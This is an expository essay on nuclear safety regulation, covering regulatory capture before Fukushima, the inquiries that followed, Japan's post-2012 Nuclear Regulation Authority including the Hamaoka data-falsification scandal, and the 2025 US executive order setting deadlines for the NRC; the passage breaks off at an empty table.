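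Even TEPCO's own estimate of the tsunami risk should have worried the regulator. TEPCO put the chance of a wave above the design height at about one in 10,000 per year. Operators had put the chance of core damage from causes inside a plant at about one in a million per reactor per year. If every such wave damaged a core, tsunamis would be about 100 times as likely to cause core damage as all the internal causes combined.

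In August 2002, NISA officials asked TEPCO to calculate the effects of the kind of earthquake described in the new assessment if it struck off Fukushima, according to a TEPCO employee's email that later emerged in court. TEPCO's staff resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA dropped the request. By 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA kept no record of its evaluations and published nothing about them, so outside experts could not object.

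In September 2006 the NSC revised its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them, including for tsunamis. TEPCO's engineers had a contractor use the 2002 assessment to calculate how high a tsunami could reach. In spring 2008 the contractor estimated 8.4 to 10.2 metres near the seawater intakes and about 15.7 metres where the water ran up the slope at the southern end of the site. Accounts of the estimate differ because some give the height near the shore and others the height the water would reach on land.

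Senior managers heard the results in June 2008. Staff thought a sea wall would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. In July Sakae Muto, an executive in the nuclear division, decided to ask the society of civil engineers to study the question further before the company built anything. TEPCO's timeline (TEPCO, 2011) confirms that the company made the calculation and referred the method to the society. TEPCO has defended the decision by calling the calculation a trial based on hypothetical assumptions. Asking for more research was reasonable, but TEPCO did not take cheaper precautions while it waited, such as fitting watertight doors to its electrical equipment rooms.

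NISA had another opportunity in June 2009, when its expert panel discussed TEPCO's interim report on earthquake safety. *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late* (Miyasaka, 2021) reconstructs the exchange. One member asked why the report ignored the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had left sand far inland. TEPCO answered that there was little sign of damage. The member replied that researchers put the earthquake's magnitude at about 8.5, and NISA's staff ended the argument by promising that the final report would cover the Jogan event. NISA approved the interim report in July.

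The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO postponed it to January 2016 on its own authority and never submitted it. NISA did not object effectively to the delay. In September 2009, TEPCO told NISA officials orally that a tsunami might exceed 6 metres, enough to disable the seawater pumps. The officials gave no special instructions. On 3 March 2011, according to the Investigation Committee, TEPCO asked the education ministry to change the wording of a revised earthquake assessment, partly because the draft suggested that earthquakes like Jogan had been frequent.

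Four days later TEPCO told NISA that a wave could exceed 10 metres. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) describes a meeting that week between regulators and utility officials about a worst-case scenario. NISA learned of the most alarming estimate almost three years after TEPCO's managers did. But NISA had known about the 2002 assessment all along and could have insisted on the calculation then.

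### The rule on long power failures

A plant that loses power from both the grid and its emergency generators is in a station blackout. Batteries can run some instruments and cooling for a few hours, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Miyasaka cites a 1994 American analysis of a reactor similar to Fukushima's. According to that analysis, if the batteries lasted six hours, the water would fall to the top of the fuel after 15 to 17 hours, and the core would begin to melt about two hours later.

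Japan's 1977 guidelines required a plant to survive only a short blackout, which officials took to mean about 30 minutes. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) kept the rule when it revised the guidelines in 1990. According to the private Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, the revision explicitly ruled out any need to consider a prolonged loss of power. The official commentary's reasoning was that operators could restore power lines or repair generators. It also allowed designers to disregard a total loss of power if the emergency equipment was highly reliable.

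This reasoning works only if the different power supplies fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the grid fails for a long time once in 100 years, and that each of two generators fails to start one time in 100. A long blackout is then very unlikely:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year

But if once in 1,000 years an earthquake cuts the grid and its tsunami floods both generators, that single cause makes a long blackout about 1,000 times as likely. More reliable generators would hardly help, because seawater would disable them too.

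American and French regulators had reached different conclusions from Japan's. The NRC adopted a rule on station blackouts in 1988, and France introduced special requirements for them in the 1980s. In December 1999 a storm flooded the French plant at Blayais and disabled pumps and electrical equipment. The plant's owner, Électricité de France, then prepared for blackouts of three days instead of one. In 2004 a tsunami flooded a pump at a plant near Madras in India. Miyasaka complains that Japanese nuclear journals and reports rarely mentioned either event.

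A working group of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) examined blackouts at nuclear plants in the early 1990s. In its June 1993 report, the group acknowledged that other countries had rules on blackouts, and recommended better training and a study of the risk at each plant. It also judged that a serious blackout was less likely in Japan because Japanese power supplies were more reliable. The recommendations had no effect. In 1992 the NSC had urged operators to prepare for severe accidents voluntarily, and that remained the policy until 2011.

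The best evidence that the industry influenced this decision comes from documents that the regulators had been reluctant to release. The National Diet of Japan's commission, which had to use its legal powers to get the evidence, found that officials had told operators they need not consider a station blackout, then asked them to write a report explaining why. Its English summary attributes the request to NISA, but papers that the NSC released in June 2012 show that an NSC working group made such a request of TEPCO in 1992, nine years before NISA existed. A regulator may reasonably ask a company for data on how often generators fail, but these officials had already chosen the conclusion and wanted the company to justify it.

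Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired the government inquiry, said in PBS's *Was Fukushima an Accident Waiting to Happen* that he had the impression nobody at TEPCO gave a total loss of power further thought once the government had decided it need not be considered. NISA failed to pass on measures that the American NRC had ordered in 2002 for keeping reactors cool after a terrorist attack. The Diet's commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident. From 2010, as regulators began to consider binding rules on severe accidents, the utilities lobbied to delay the rules because they wanted to avoid lawsuits and expensive changes to running reactors.

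On 11 March 2011 the earthquake cut the grid connection to Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami then flooded the area around reactors 1 to 4 and disabled generators, switchgear and batteries. TEPCO had based its procedures on the assumption that a plant could cope with a blackout for eight hours. The cores of reactors 1 to 3 melted over the following days, and the government ordered 146,520 people to leave their homes. One air-cooled generator kept working at reactors 5 and 6, which stood on higher ground, and both reactors shut down safely.

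### Two inquiries

Prime Minister Naoto Kan's cabinet set up the government inquiry in May 2011. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party suspected that Kan would use the inquiry to blame earlier governments, which the party had led while Japan built its reactors. That autumn, the party helped push a law through the Diet to create a separate commission of ten outside experts, the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history.

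The Diet's commission could demand documents and ask parliament to use its own investigative powers. In about six months it interviewed 1,167 people, held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews, and broadcast nearly all its meetings. The Investigation Committee interviewed 772 people for a total of about 1,479 hours, but in private and only with their consent. Officials on loan from ministries worked in its secretariat. Hatamura argued that witnesses would reveal more in private, which may have been true of engineers describing their own mistakes. But witnesses had less reason to volunteer evidence that would embarrass their ministry, and the 1992 request shows how much compulsory powers could add.

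Both inquiries reported in July 2012. The Diet's commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It called their relationship a typical example of "regulatory capture", in which oversight effectively ceases. The government inquiry agreed that TEPCO and NISA had prepared badly, but put more weight on NISA's weak expertise and on how seldom earthquake specialists met reactor specialists. *Lessons From Fukushima* points out that the government inquiry did not discuss the close ties between officials and utilities. The inquiry still recommended a regulator independent of anyone promoting nuclear power, with its own money and staff.

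The commission was wrong about some things. It suspected that the earthquake had damaged reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived. The other inquiries thought this unlikely, and Japan's new regulator rejected it in 2014. The commission also wrote that a lack of expertise had "resulted in" capture, which blurs the difference between the two problems. A regulator that lacks expertise may make the same decision as a captured one, but training would fix only the lack of expertise.

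By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence for capture is much stronger in Japan than at Davis-Besse. It is easy to argue that protecting a coastal plant from floods serves the public interest, though harder to defend a particular wall height. The utilities deliberately resisted rules for years, through an association that existed partly to do so, and regulators repeatedly gave way on earthquake checks, blackouts and severe accidents. It is hard to show how much the industry's pressure changed policy, because METI wanted nuclear power for strategic reasons and might have chosen weak rules without any lobbying. The commission wrote that TEPCO obeyed METI on policy while weakening the regulations. Capture and the government's strategic goals pushed NISA in the same direction, and the surviving records do not show how much each contributed.

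The commission made seven recommendations:

1. a permanent Diet committee to supervise the regulator;
2. clearer lines of command in an emergency;
3. long-term health care and better information for residents;
4. closer supervision of operators and of their dealings with regulators;
5. a new regulator independent of operators, promoters and politics;
6. nuclear laws rewritten to meet world standards;
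7. further independent investigations.

Under the fifth recommendation, the most detailed, the new regulator would publish minutes of its negotiations, and its officials could not return to the ministries they came from. The Diet would make the final choice of commissioners. This is in some tension with independence from politics, but it would at least have made the choice in public view. Japan's Cabinet Office noted that the first, the seventh and part of the fourth were addressed to the Diet, so ministers could not carry out the whole list.

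### Could a stricter regulator have prevented it?

Much of the tsunami evidence looks clearer now than it did in 2008. Seismologists told the Investigation Committee that hardly anyone had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench, and that they had disagreed about whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. The government's Central Disaster Management Council left such a tsunami earthquake out of its plans in 2006. Its staff explained that they needed firmer evidence because a plan creates legal duties. They were planning for whole coastlines, not only for reactors, so their choice can be explained without assuming that the nuclear industry had captured them.

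But a nuclear regulator should worry about rarer events than someone planning coastal evacuation routes, because an accident can do so much more damage. NISA knew by 2006 what would happen if the water rose above 10 metres, and it did not need to predict the 2011 earthquake to act on that. Officials elsewhere acted on weaker warnings. Ibaraki Prefecture's nuclear safety staff noticed that a local hazard map showed higher flooding at the Tokai Daini plant than its designers had assumed. According to Miyasaka, the improvements that followed kept cooling pumps running there in March 2011, though the Diet's commission thought the plant had also been lucky.

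In his preface to the English summary, Kurokawa also called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributed it to habits of Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and reluctance to question authority. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. According to a note in *Lessons From Fukushima*, the Japanese version was vaguer and did not directly mention culture as a cause. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the *Financial Times* that blaming culture lets the people who made the decisions escape responsibility.

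Curtis had the better argument. The American AEC also hid experts' doubts, and in Japan the Ibaraki officials and the panel member who raised the Jogan tsunami did question authority. Deference may have made it harder for a young NISA official to challenge TEPCO, but it does not explain why NISA was part of a ministry that wanted more reactors. An OECD Nuclear Energy Agency report (2024) treats national traits more cautiously, as traits that can help safety as well as hinder it. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) identifies the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture as an important contributing factor. This is a claim about organisations, which managers can change.

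The most serious challenge to the causal claim came from Japan's Supreme Court. About 3,700 residents and evacuees had sued the state for failing to use its powers over TEPCO, and three of the four appeal rulings had gone in their favour. On 17 June 2022 the court ruled for the state, three to one. The majority reasoned that if METI had ordered protection based on the 2002 assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to stop the tsunami it had calculated, which would have come mainly from the south-east. The real earthquake was far larger, and its tsunami also came from the east, so a lot of water would probably have got past the wall. The majority did not decide whether officials should have foreseen a tsunami or had broken the law by doing nothing.

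In a long dissent, Justice Mamoru Miura concluded that the state was liable. He argued that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to require action, which the minister should have ordered long before 2011. Because nobody could be sure that a wall would hold, he said, a competent response would also have included watertight doors and other barriers around vital equipment. He found that these measures were technically possible and would probably have prevented the accident.

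Miura's account fits the engineering better. One surviving generator was enough for the fifth and sixth reactors, so TEPCO did not have to keep the whole site dry. The majority's doubt about one particular order is still reasonable, because a wall begun after the 2008 estimate would probably have been unfinished in March 2011, and nobody can test whether different doors would have kept the water out. But an independent regulator could have made other demands, which the court did not assess. If NISA had adopted a blackout rule like the American one and required protection against flooding, TEPCO might have had dry batteries and portable pumps whatever the height of the wave.

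Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's former executives, but a citizens' panel overruled them. In 2016 court-appointed lawyers brought criminal charges against three of the executives for professional negligence over deaths that included those of hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro; the third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. The judges held that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to make the executives expect a tsunami above 10 metres.

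That conclusion conflicts with Miura's view of the same assessment, though a criminal conviction also requires stronger proof. In a civil case, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in July 2022 to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, finding that they could have prevented the accident by making key rooms watertight. The Tokyo High Court reversed that ruling in June 2025. Prosecutors never charged anyone from NISA.

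## Japan's regulator since 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which also took over the Nuclear Safety Commission's work. Only two of the country's reactors were running, and the Liberal Democratic Party, which returned to power that December, wanted many of the others restarted. Since then the NRA has refused to let one reactor restart and has kept several more waiting for over a decade. But it has also let the government decide how long reactors may run, and in August 2026 it relaxed a deadline that was about to force a plant to stop operating.

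### A commission outside METI

The NRA has a chair and four other commissioners. It is administratively part of the Ministry of the Environment, but no minister can direct its decisions. It issues binding rules in its own name. The prime minister appoints commissioners for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. They can lose their seats early only on grounds listed in the law, such as a serious breach of duty.

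The Diet's consent to appointments is a weak check when the governing parties control both houses, but a government can't be sure how its appointees will act. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whose demands had annoyed the utilities, left the NRA in 2014, and Shinzo Abe's government chose the geologist Akira Ishiwatari to succeed him. Nine years later, Ishiwatari cast the only vote against the government's policy on old reactors.

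Most of the NRA's first staff came from NISA, much as the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulators. To stop them from planning a return to METI, the law barred NRA officials from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years. These officials also may not take jobs in the nuclear industry, according to *Don't Undermine the Independence of Nuclear Regulation* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The "no-return rule" doesn't cover moves from those ministries to the NRA. Hiroshi Katayama, who became head of the NRA's staff in July 2022, had started his career at METI.

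The NRA also gained the power to apply new rules to old plants. Its new standards took effect in July 2013, and every existing reactor had to meet them before it could restart. The same reform limited a reactor's working life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20.

One new rule required each plant to have a separate building from which operators could keep the reactor cool after a terrorist attack. Companies had five years from the NRA's approval of a plant's construction plans to finish the building. In 2019 several utilities asked for more time and the NRA refused. Sendai 1 and 2, in the south-west, missed their deadlines and had to stop in 2020. The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* lists them among nine reactors that had restarted by then. The NRA was willing to stop reactors that were earning money, whereas NISA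 had let TEPCO postpone its final earthquake report for years.

### Long reviews and one refusal

The NRA's official target for a review was two years. The Sendai reactors won approval in September 2014, 14 months after their owner applied. Tomari 3, on Hokkaido, took 12 years, from July 2013 to July 2025. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that only 15 reactors had restarted by September 2026, with another 17 in the process.

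The NRA's decision on Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast, is better evidence of its independence than the length of its reviews. A regulator's reviews can also run long because it has too few geologists or because applicants keep submitting poor data.

The NRA's standards forbid important safety equipment directly above an active fault, because stronger walls can't protect a building if the ground splits beneath it. A fault counts as active if the operator can't rule out that it has moved in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. The reactor's owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, applied for a review in November 2015. The outcome depended on whether a fault about 300 metres north of the reactor building was active and whether it continued under the reactor.

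The company argued that the fault was neither active nor connected to the ground under the reactor. But its application contained more than a thousand errors, and in 2020 the NRA learned that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from its boreholes without saying so. The NRA suspended the review and later made the company resubmit the disputed part. In 2024 the reviewers concluded that the evidence did not rule out either that the fault was active or that it was connected to the ground under the reactor. On 13 November the commissioners formally refused the application, their first refusal under the 2013 standards.

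The company had to bear the burden of proof at Tsuruga, so any remaining doubt was a reason to refuse. Many NRC staff at Davis-Besse had been unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. A company may find it impossible to prove that a fault is harmless, so a rule like Japan's will sometimes close a safe reactor. The standard accepts more of these mistakes to avoid an accident. The NRA was in an easier position than the NRC had been, because Tsuruga 2 had been idle since 2011 and refusing it did not take any electricity off the grid.

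TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the largest in the world, was much more valuable to the government. The NRA approved the plant's reactors 6 and 7 in December 2017. It later learned that an employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card and that TEPCO had left intruder detectors broken. In April 2021 it barred the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It kept the ban until December 2023, more than a year after the prime minister had called for the plant to restart.

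Even then, TEPCO waited for the consent of the governor of Niigata Prefecture, who agreed in November 2025. No law requires a governor's consent, but utilities treat it as necessary. Reactor 6 restarted in January 2026 (PINA, *Japan restarts nuclear power plant almost 15 years since Fukushima disaster*, 2026). The NRA's ban accounted for fewer than three of the eight years between approval and restart.

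### What the shutdown cost

Before the accident, Japan got about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. It replaced most of that with imported fossil fuel, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi examined whether people had died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes.

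Some regional utilities had depended on nuclear power much more than others, so prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 percent in some regions. Neidell and his colleagues first estimated how much less electricity people used as prices rose. Then they compared death rates at similar temperatures under different prices. In very cold weather, higher prices went with more deaths. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which held 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national figure would be

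1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths

They compare their estimate of 1,280 deaths with an earlier estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi. The comparison depends heavily on which count is used for the evacuation. The Asia Pacific Initiative gives 2,301 deaths related to the disaster and the evacuation in Fukushima Prefecture by March 2020, and none from direct radiation exposure. The scaled-up figure of 4,600 is larger than either count, but the scaling is uncertain because people outside the big cities may heat their homes differently, often with kerosene.

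The effect of prices is also hard to separate from everything else that changed after March 2011. The government ran campaigns urging people to save electricity, and some households would have turned off heaters whatever the price. *Energy Saving May Kill*, by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, linked those campaigns to more deaths on very hot days, as people used less air conditioning. This finding makes it more plausible that losing so much electricity caused deaths, but also shows that price wasn't the only cause. Neither estimate includes deaths from the extra air pollution.

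These deaths are a serious argument against keeping safe reactors closed, but a weaker one against the NRA. Its standards did not exist until July 2013 and it approved no reactor until September 2014, so a faster review could not have made much difference during nearly all of the period Neidell and his colleagues studied. Their estimate does not cover the years when Tomari and Hamaoka were still waiting, or account for any accident that the shutdown or the new flood walls may have prevented.

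### The vote on reactor lifetimes

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up the price of imported fuel, and that August Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for more restarts, new reactors and longer lives for old ones. The NRA enforced the law that set the 60-year limit on reactor operation. METI wanted to move the limit to the electricity law, which METI administers, and to stop counting years that a reactor had spent idle because of safety reviews or certain court orders. A reactor idle for 12 such years could run until it was 72 years old.

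The NRA's commissioners took up the subject publicly in October, but their staff had started earlier. In December the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an antinuclear group, published an internal NRA document, and the NRA acknowledged that its staff had met with METI officials seven times between July and September without keeping minutes. The NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, denied that the meetings had compromised its independence. Two agencies with connected laws have to talk to each other, and nobody showed that METI's officials had dictated the NRA's position. But Japan had rebuilt its regulator partly because NISA and the utilities settled so much in private, and the NRA's staff should have known to keep a record, as the NRA later told them to do.

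On 8 February 2023 the commissioners postponed a decision on the change because Ishiwatari objected. The cabinet adopted its energy policy on 10 February without waiting for them. On 13 February the commissioners approved the change by four votes to one.

Ishiwatari said that no new scientific finding justified it and that it didn't make reactors safer. He also pointed out that the more carefully the NRA examined a reactor, the older that reactor could be when it finally ran. Tomoyuki Sugiyama, who voted in favour, also complained of haste, saying that outsiders' deadlines had rushed the commissioners.

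The majority's position was defensible. In July 2020 the NRA had already taken the view that how long Japan should use its reactors was a policy question, and that its own job was to check whether each one was still safe. Under the new system it reviews a reactor after 30 years, earlier than before, and at least once every ten years after that, and it can close a reactor that fails. Steel and concrete don't wear out at a fixed age. Still, a fixed limit was useful because nobody could argue with it, whereas the NRA now has to show that a particular old reactor doesn't meet safety standards.

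The Diet passed the change in May 2023, and it took full effect in June 2025. By Carpenter's standard, which reads the public interest from the statutes, the elected legislature was exercising its authority, though the cabinet had left the regulator little time to disagree. Ishiwatari left when his second term ended in September 2024. He had served for ten years, so his departure isn't good evidence that the government punished him. The NRA still refused Tsuruga 2 two months later.

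### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on a part of the Pacific coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, and the government had it shut down in 2011. The company applied to restart reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. To get approval, it had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, which determines how strong the buildings and pipes must be.

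Chubu told the NRA that it generated sets of 20 simulated earthquake waves and used the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), its employees first picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others to make it look average. To use invented figures, if honest simulations give peak forces averaging 1,000 units, an employee who wants 900 can keep running the program, save a result of 900, and add 19 more that average about 900. Each wave is a genuine output of the program, so a reviewer who sees only those 20 has little to object to. To detect the selection, the reviewer needs all the discarded runs or an independent calculation.

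The NRA had neither, and in September 2023 its reviewers broadly accepted Chubu's figures. It began investigating in 2025 after a tip from outside the company, and Chubu admitted the problem on 5 January 2026. The NRA halted the review and inspected the company's offices. That September, a committee of outside lawyers reported improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments and could not judge the other 17 because it lacked records. Senior managers had dismissed concerns that employees raised in 2019 and 2021.

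World Nuclear News reports the committee's finding that staff felt pressure from managers over delays to the restart. Critics of slow reviews could reasonably take this as a warning, since every extra year made an honest but unfavourable result more damaging. But the committee also found that the manipulation began by 2012 at the latest, before Chubu had applied for anything. A source cited in The Mainichi's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) put the possible start even earlier, after an earthquake in August 2009 shook reactor 5 beyond its design limits. If so, the company was already cheating when NISA was its regulator.

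Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and on 25 September the company filed papers to withdraw both applications, so the NRA did not have to issue a second refusal (Japan Today, *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*). On 26 November Chubu gave METI's minister an improvement plan and announced discipline for seven former executives (Jiji Press, 2026, *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*). At the start of December the NRA had not yet imposed its own penalty. Its staff had put the violation in the worst of four categories, and Japanese media expected a decision before the end of the year (Zhang, 2026, *Seismic Data Falsification at a Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"*).

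The NRA handled the tip far better than the ministry handled Kei Sugaoka's letter in 2000, when officials gave TEPCO his name. But the NRA's independence from METI did not help it recognize that Chubu's calculations were misleading, because that required engineers with the time to repeat them.

### Pressure for faster reviews in 2026

The scandal broke just as the government was committing itself to more reactors. In June METI drafted the first numerical targets since the accident for replacing old reactors, up to five by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, and the government made them policy in July (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). Some of the reasons were commercial, including the need for electricity for AI, data centres and chip factories (Taipei Times, *Japan aims to replace nuclear reactors by 2050s*, 2026). Others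 were strategic. A global oil crisis had again exposed Japan's dependence on imported fuel, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing for more restarts (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026).

Business leaders and politicians wanted the NRA to change as well. The business association Keizai Doyukai asked for more efficient and predictable reviews, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *Keizai Doyukai Calls for Upgrade of Nuclear Regulation* (2026). The Forum also reports that in July the Japan Innovation Party proposed closer dialogue between regulators and utilities, earlier notice of review schedules and an end to the 60-year limit. The party wanted to revise the limits on where NRA staff may work, while keeping restrictions on senior officials, and cited advice from an IAEA review of the regulator.

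Relaxing the no-return rule could help the NRA recruit young engineers, who may avoid an agency that closes off part of their later careers. Hamaoka showed how much the NRA needs skilled people. An editorial in Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, opposed any relaxation, arguing that it would undermine the regulator's independence. The party opposes nuclear power, but NISA's history strongly supports its worry. Keeping the rule for senior officials alone would only partly address that worry, because junior reviewers may also hope for a post at METI.

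Earlier notice of schedules seems harmless by comparison, as long as the dates don't bind the reviewers. The government's energy package of 26 August is vaguer. Ohno (2026) writes in *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* that it calls for "enhancing and strengthening the nuclear regulatory framework", which could mean more inspectors or quicker approvals.

On the same day, the NRA announced that it would relax the deadline for building counter-terrorism centres. Operators will now have five years from the start of a reactor's operation, instead of from the approval of its construction plans, according to RYT9's *Japan Extends Construction Time for Counter-Terrorism Centres* (2026). Onagawa 2, north of Fukushima, had been due to stop in December because its centre wasn't ready.

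The old deadline was somewhat arbitrary, since it ran even while a reactor stood idle and posed much less danger. But the new one lets reactors run longer without the protection. The five years allowed for finishing the building used to run from approval and now run from restart. Onagawa 2 restarted about three years after approval, so it gains about three years. The matching dates don't show that the cabinet dictated the decision. Even so, the NRA gave Onagawa's owner the kind of relief it had refused other utilities in 2019.

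The requirement itself remains. In November TEPCO said that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 would start more than a year late because work on its anti-terrorism building had fallen behind (Haberler, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor 7 to Be Delayed by More Than a Year*, 2026). Workers had found uneven concrete in parts of the main structures there (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Schedule Review for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Anti-Terror Facilities*, 2026).

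## The 2025 order to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its deadlines

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor. By early December 2026 the agency had made several licensing decisions unusually quickly, but it had finished fewer than half of the new rules. Most of those that matter for reactor safety were not due until 2027.

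### Rivals, AI and 400 gigawatts

The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) contains the full text. Trump called abundant energy "a vital national- and economic-security interest" and argued that nuclear power could free the United States from dependence on rival states. It could also supply industries that use a lot of electricity, such as AI and quantum computing. He set a target of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. Spread over the 24 years from 2026, the increase comes to

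(400 − 100) ÷ 24 = 12.5 gigawatts a year

or about a dozen large reactors every year, plus replacements for any that close. American utilities had finished two since 2017.

Trump blamed the NRC for the lack of new reactors. In his order, he repeated the misleading claim that only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and accused the agency of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". He argued that the NRC's fundamental error was trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly considering the domestic and geopolitical harm caused by its caution.

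Part of this argument is sound. Trump pointed out that other energy sources also carry risks, such as air pollution. If utilities burn coal because a regulator turned down a safe reactor, the deaths from the pollution are a consequence of the refusal.

The strategic argument for faster licensing is weaker. If the NRC had licensed Vogtle's two new reactors in 18 months instead of about four years, the project would have saved two and a half years out of about 15. Faster reviews might attract companies that would otherwise never apply, but a country that urgently wanted another 300 gigawatts would probably gain more from cheaper and faster construction.

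### A duty to facilitate nuclear power

Trump ordered that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and wrote that Congress had directed this. But in the ADVANCE Act, Congress had only told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Trump also told the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to economic and national security in its licensing work.

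The order brought the NRC closer to a dual mandate than at any time since it opened in 1975. Reviewers who doubt a design are now officially instructed to consider national security as well, much as the AEC's commissioners did when they approved the Fermi reactor in 1956. But the instruction comes from a president, not a statute, and applies only as far as the law allows. Adequate protection is still the legal test for a licence.

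The parts of Trump's order that went further than Congress are political override by Carpenter's standard. Industry pressure probably played a part too. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said in Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026) that the industry had pushed for licensing reform for years and that the orders "accelerated and formalized what was already moving".

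### Deadlines backed by fee caps

The NRC already published schedules for its reviews, but they were not binding. Trump ordered it to replace them with fixed deadlines of at most 18 months for a final decision on building and running a new reactor of any type, and at most a year for a decision on letting an existing reactor keep running. The agency must set shorter limits where it can.

Fee caps enforce the deadlines. Because the NRC bills applicants by the hour, a cap shifts the cost of a long review to the agency. As a hypothetical example, a cap of $6 million at $300 an hour pays for 20,000 hours of review. If the staff need 25,000 hours, the NRC has to find the other $1.5 million elsewhere. Managers then have a reason to drop minor questions, but also important ones that come up late, as they tend to with new reactor designs. The NRC published a rule capping some fees on 16 June 2026,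 and it took effect in August.

Trump wanted the deadlines paused only for "applicant failure". The rules must also let a "reasonably diligent applicant" complete the process successfully in the time allowed. Neither provision covers a diligent company whose design turns out to need more study. If that need becomes clear in the seventeenth month, the staff can refuse the application, miss the deadline or approve the reactor with less evidence than they wanted.

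The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the staff would go past the 18-month deadline if they needed more time. "We will not issue a decision if it's not safe," he told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. He described the 18 months as a timeline the agency was challenging itself to meet. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the chairman because the order has no such exception.

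The NRC also had to lay off staff and reorganise, in consultation with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body. Trump allowed some functions to grow, including new reactor licensing, and required a team of at least 20 officials to draft the new rules. The agency's one-year summary describes a reorganisation but gives no number of job cuts. In May 2026 Sabrina Atack, a senior NRC official, said the agency had 33 rulemakings under way, compared with a usual three to six a year. She expected the agency to do in about two years what would normally take five to seven.

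### What the NRC licensed

In its summary of 20 May 2026, the NRC (2026) reported that it had renewed the licences of 18 reactors for another 20 years. It renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever. It gave TerraPower a permit to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. It also approved the restart of Palisades, a Michigan plant that was being decommissioned, and licensed the first commercial factory for TRISO fuel, which is made of tiny coated uranium particles.

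These are real achievements, but the order was only partly responsible for them. TerraPower had applied in March 2024, more than a year before Trump signed the order, and Congress had already passed the ADVANCE Act. The company still needs an operating licence.

The Robinson review is the clearest example of the NRC meeting the new deadlines, since it finished within the one-year limit. But reviewing a plant with decades of operating records is much easier than reviewing an untried design. The 18 renewals cover nearly 17 gigawatts, about a sixth of existing nuclear capacity. They help keep the existing 100 gigawatts running but don't count toward the 300 gigawatts of new capacity that Trump wants built.

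### Which rules were ready in time

Trump gave the NRC nine months, until 23 February 2026, to propose its new rules and 18 months, until 23 November, to make them final. The agency largely missed the first deadline. Its first ordinary proposal, on contested hearings, came out on 3 March. Nine days later, NRC officials told a public meeting they were still on target for November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

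The schedule soon slipped. The table compares the agency's plans in March with later dates. The March plans come from the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, and most of the later dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which runs to 1 September.

| Rule | Planned date of proposal | Actual date of proposal | Final rule |
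|---|---|---|---|
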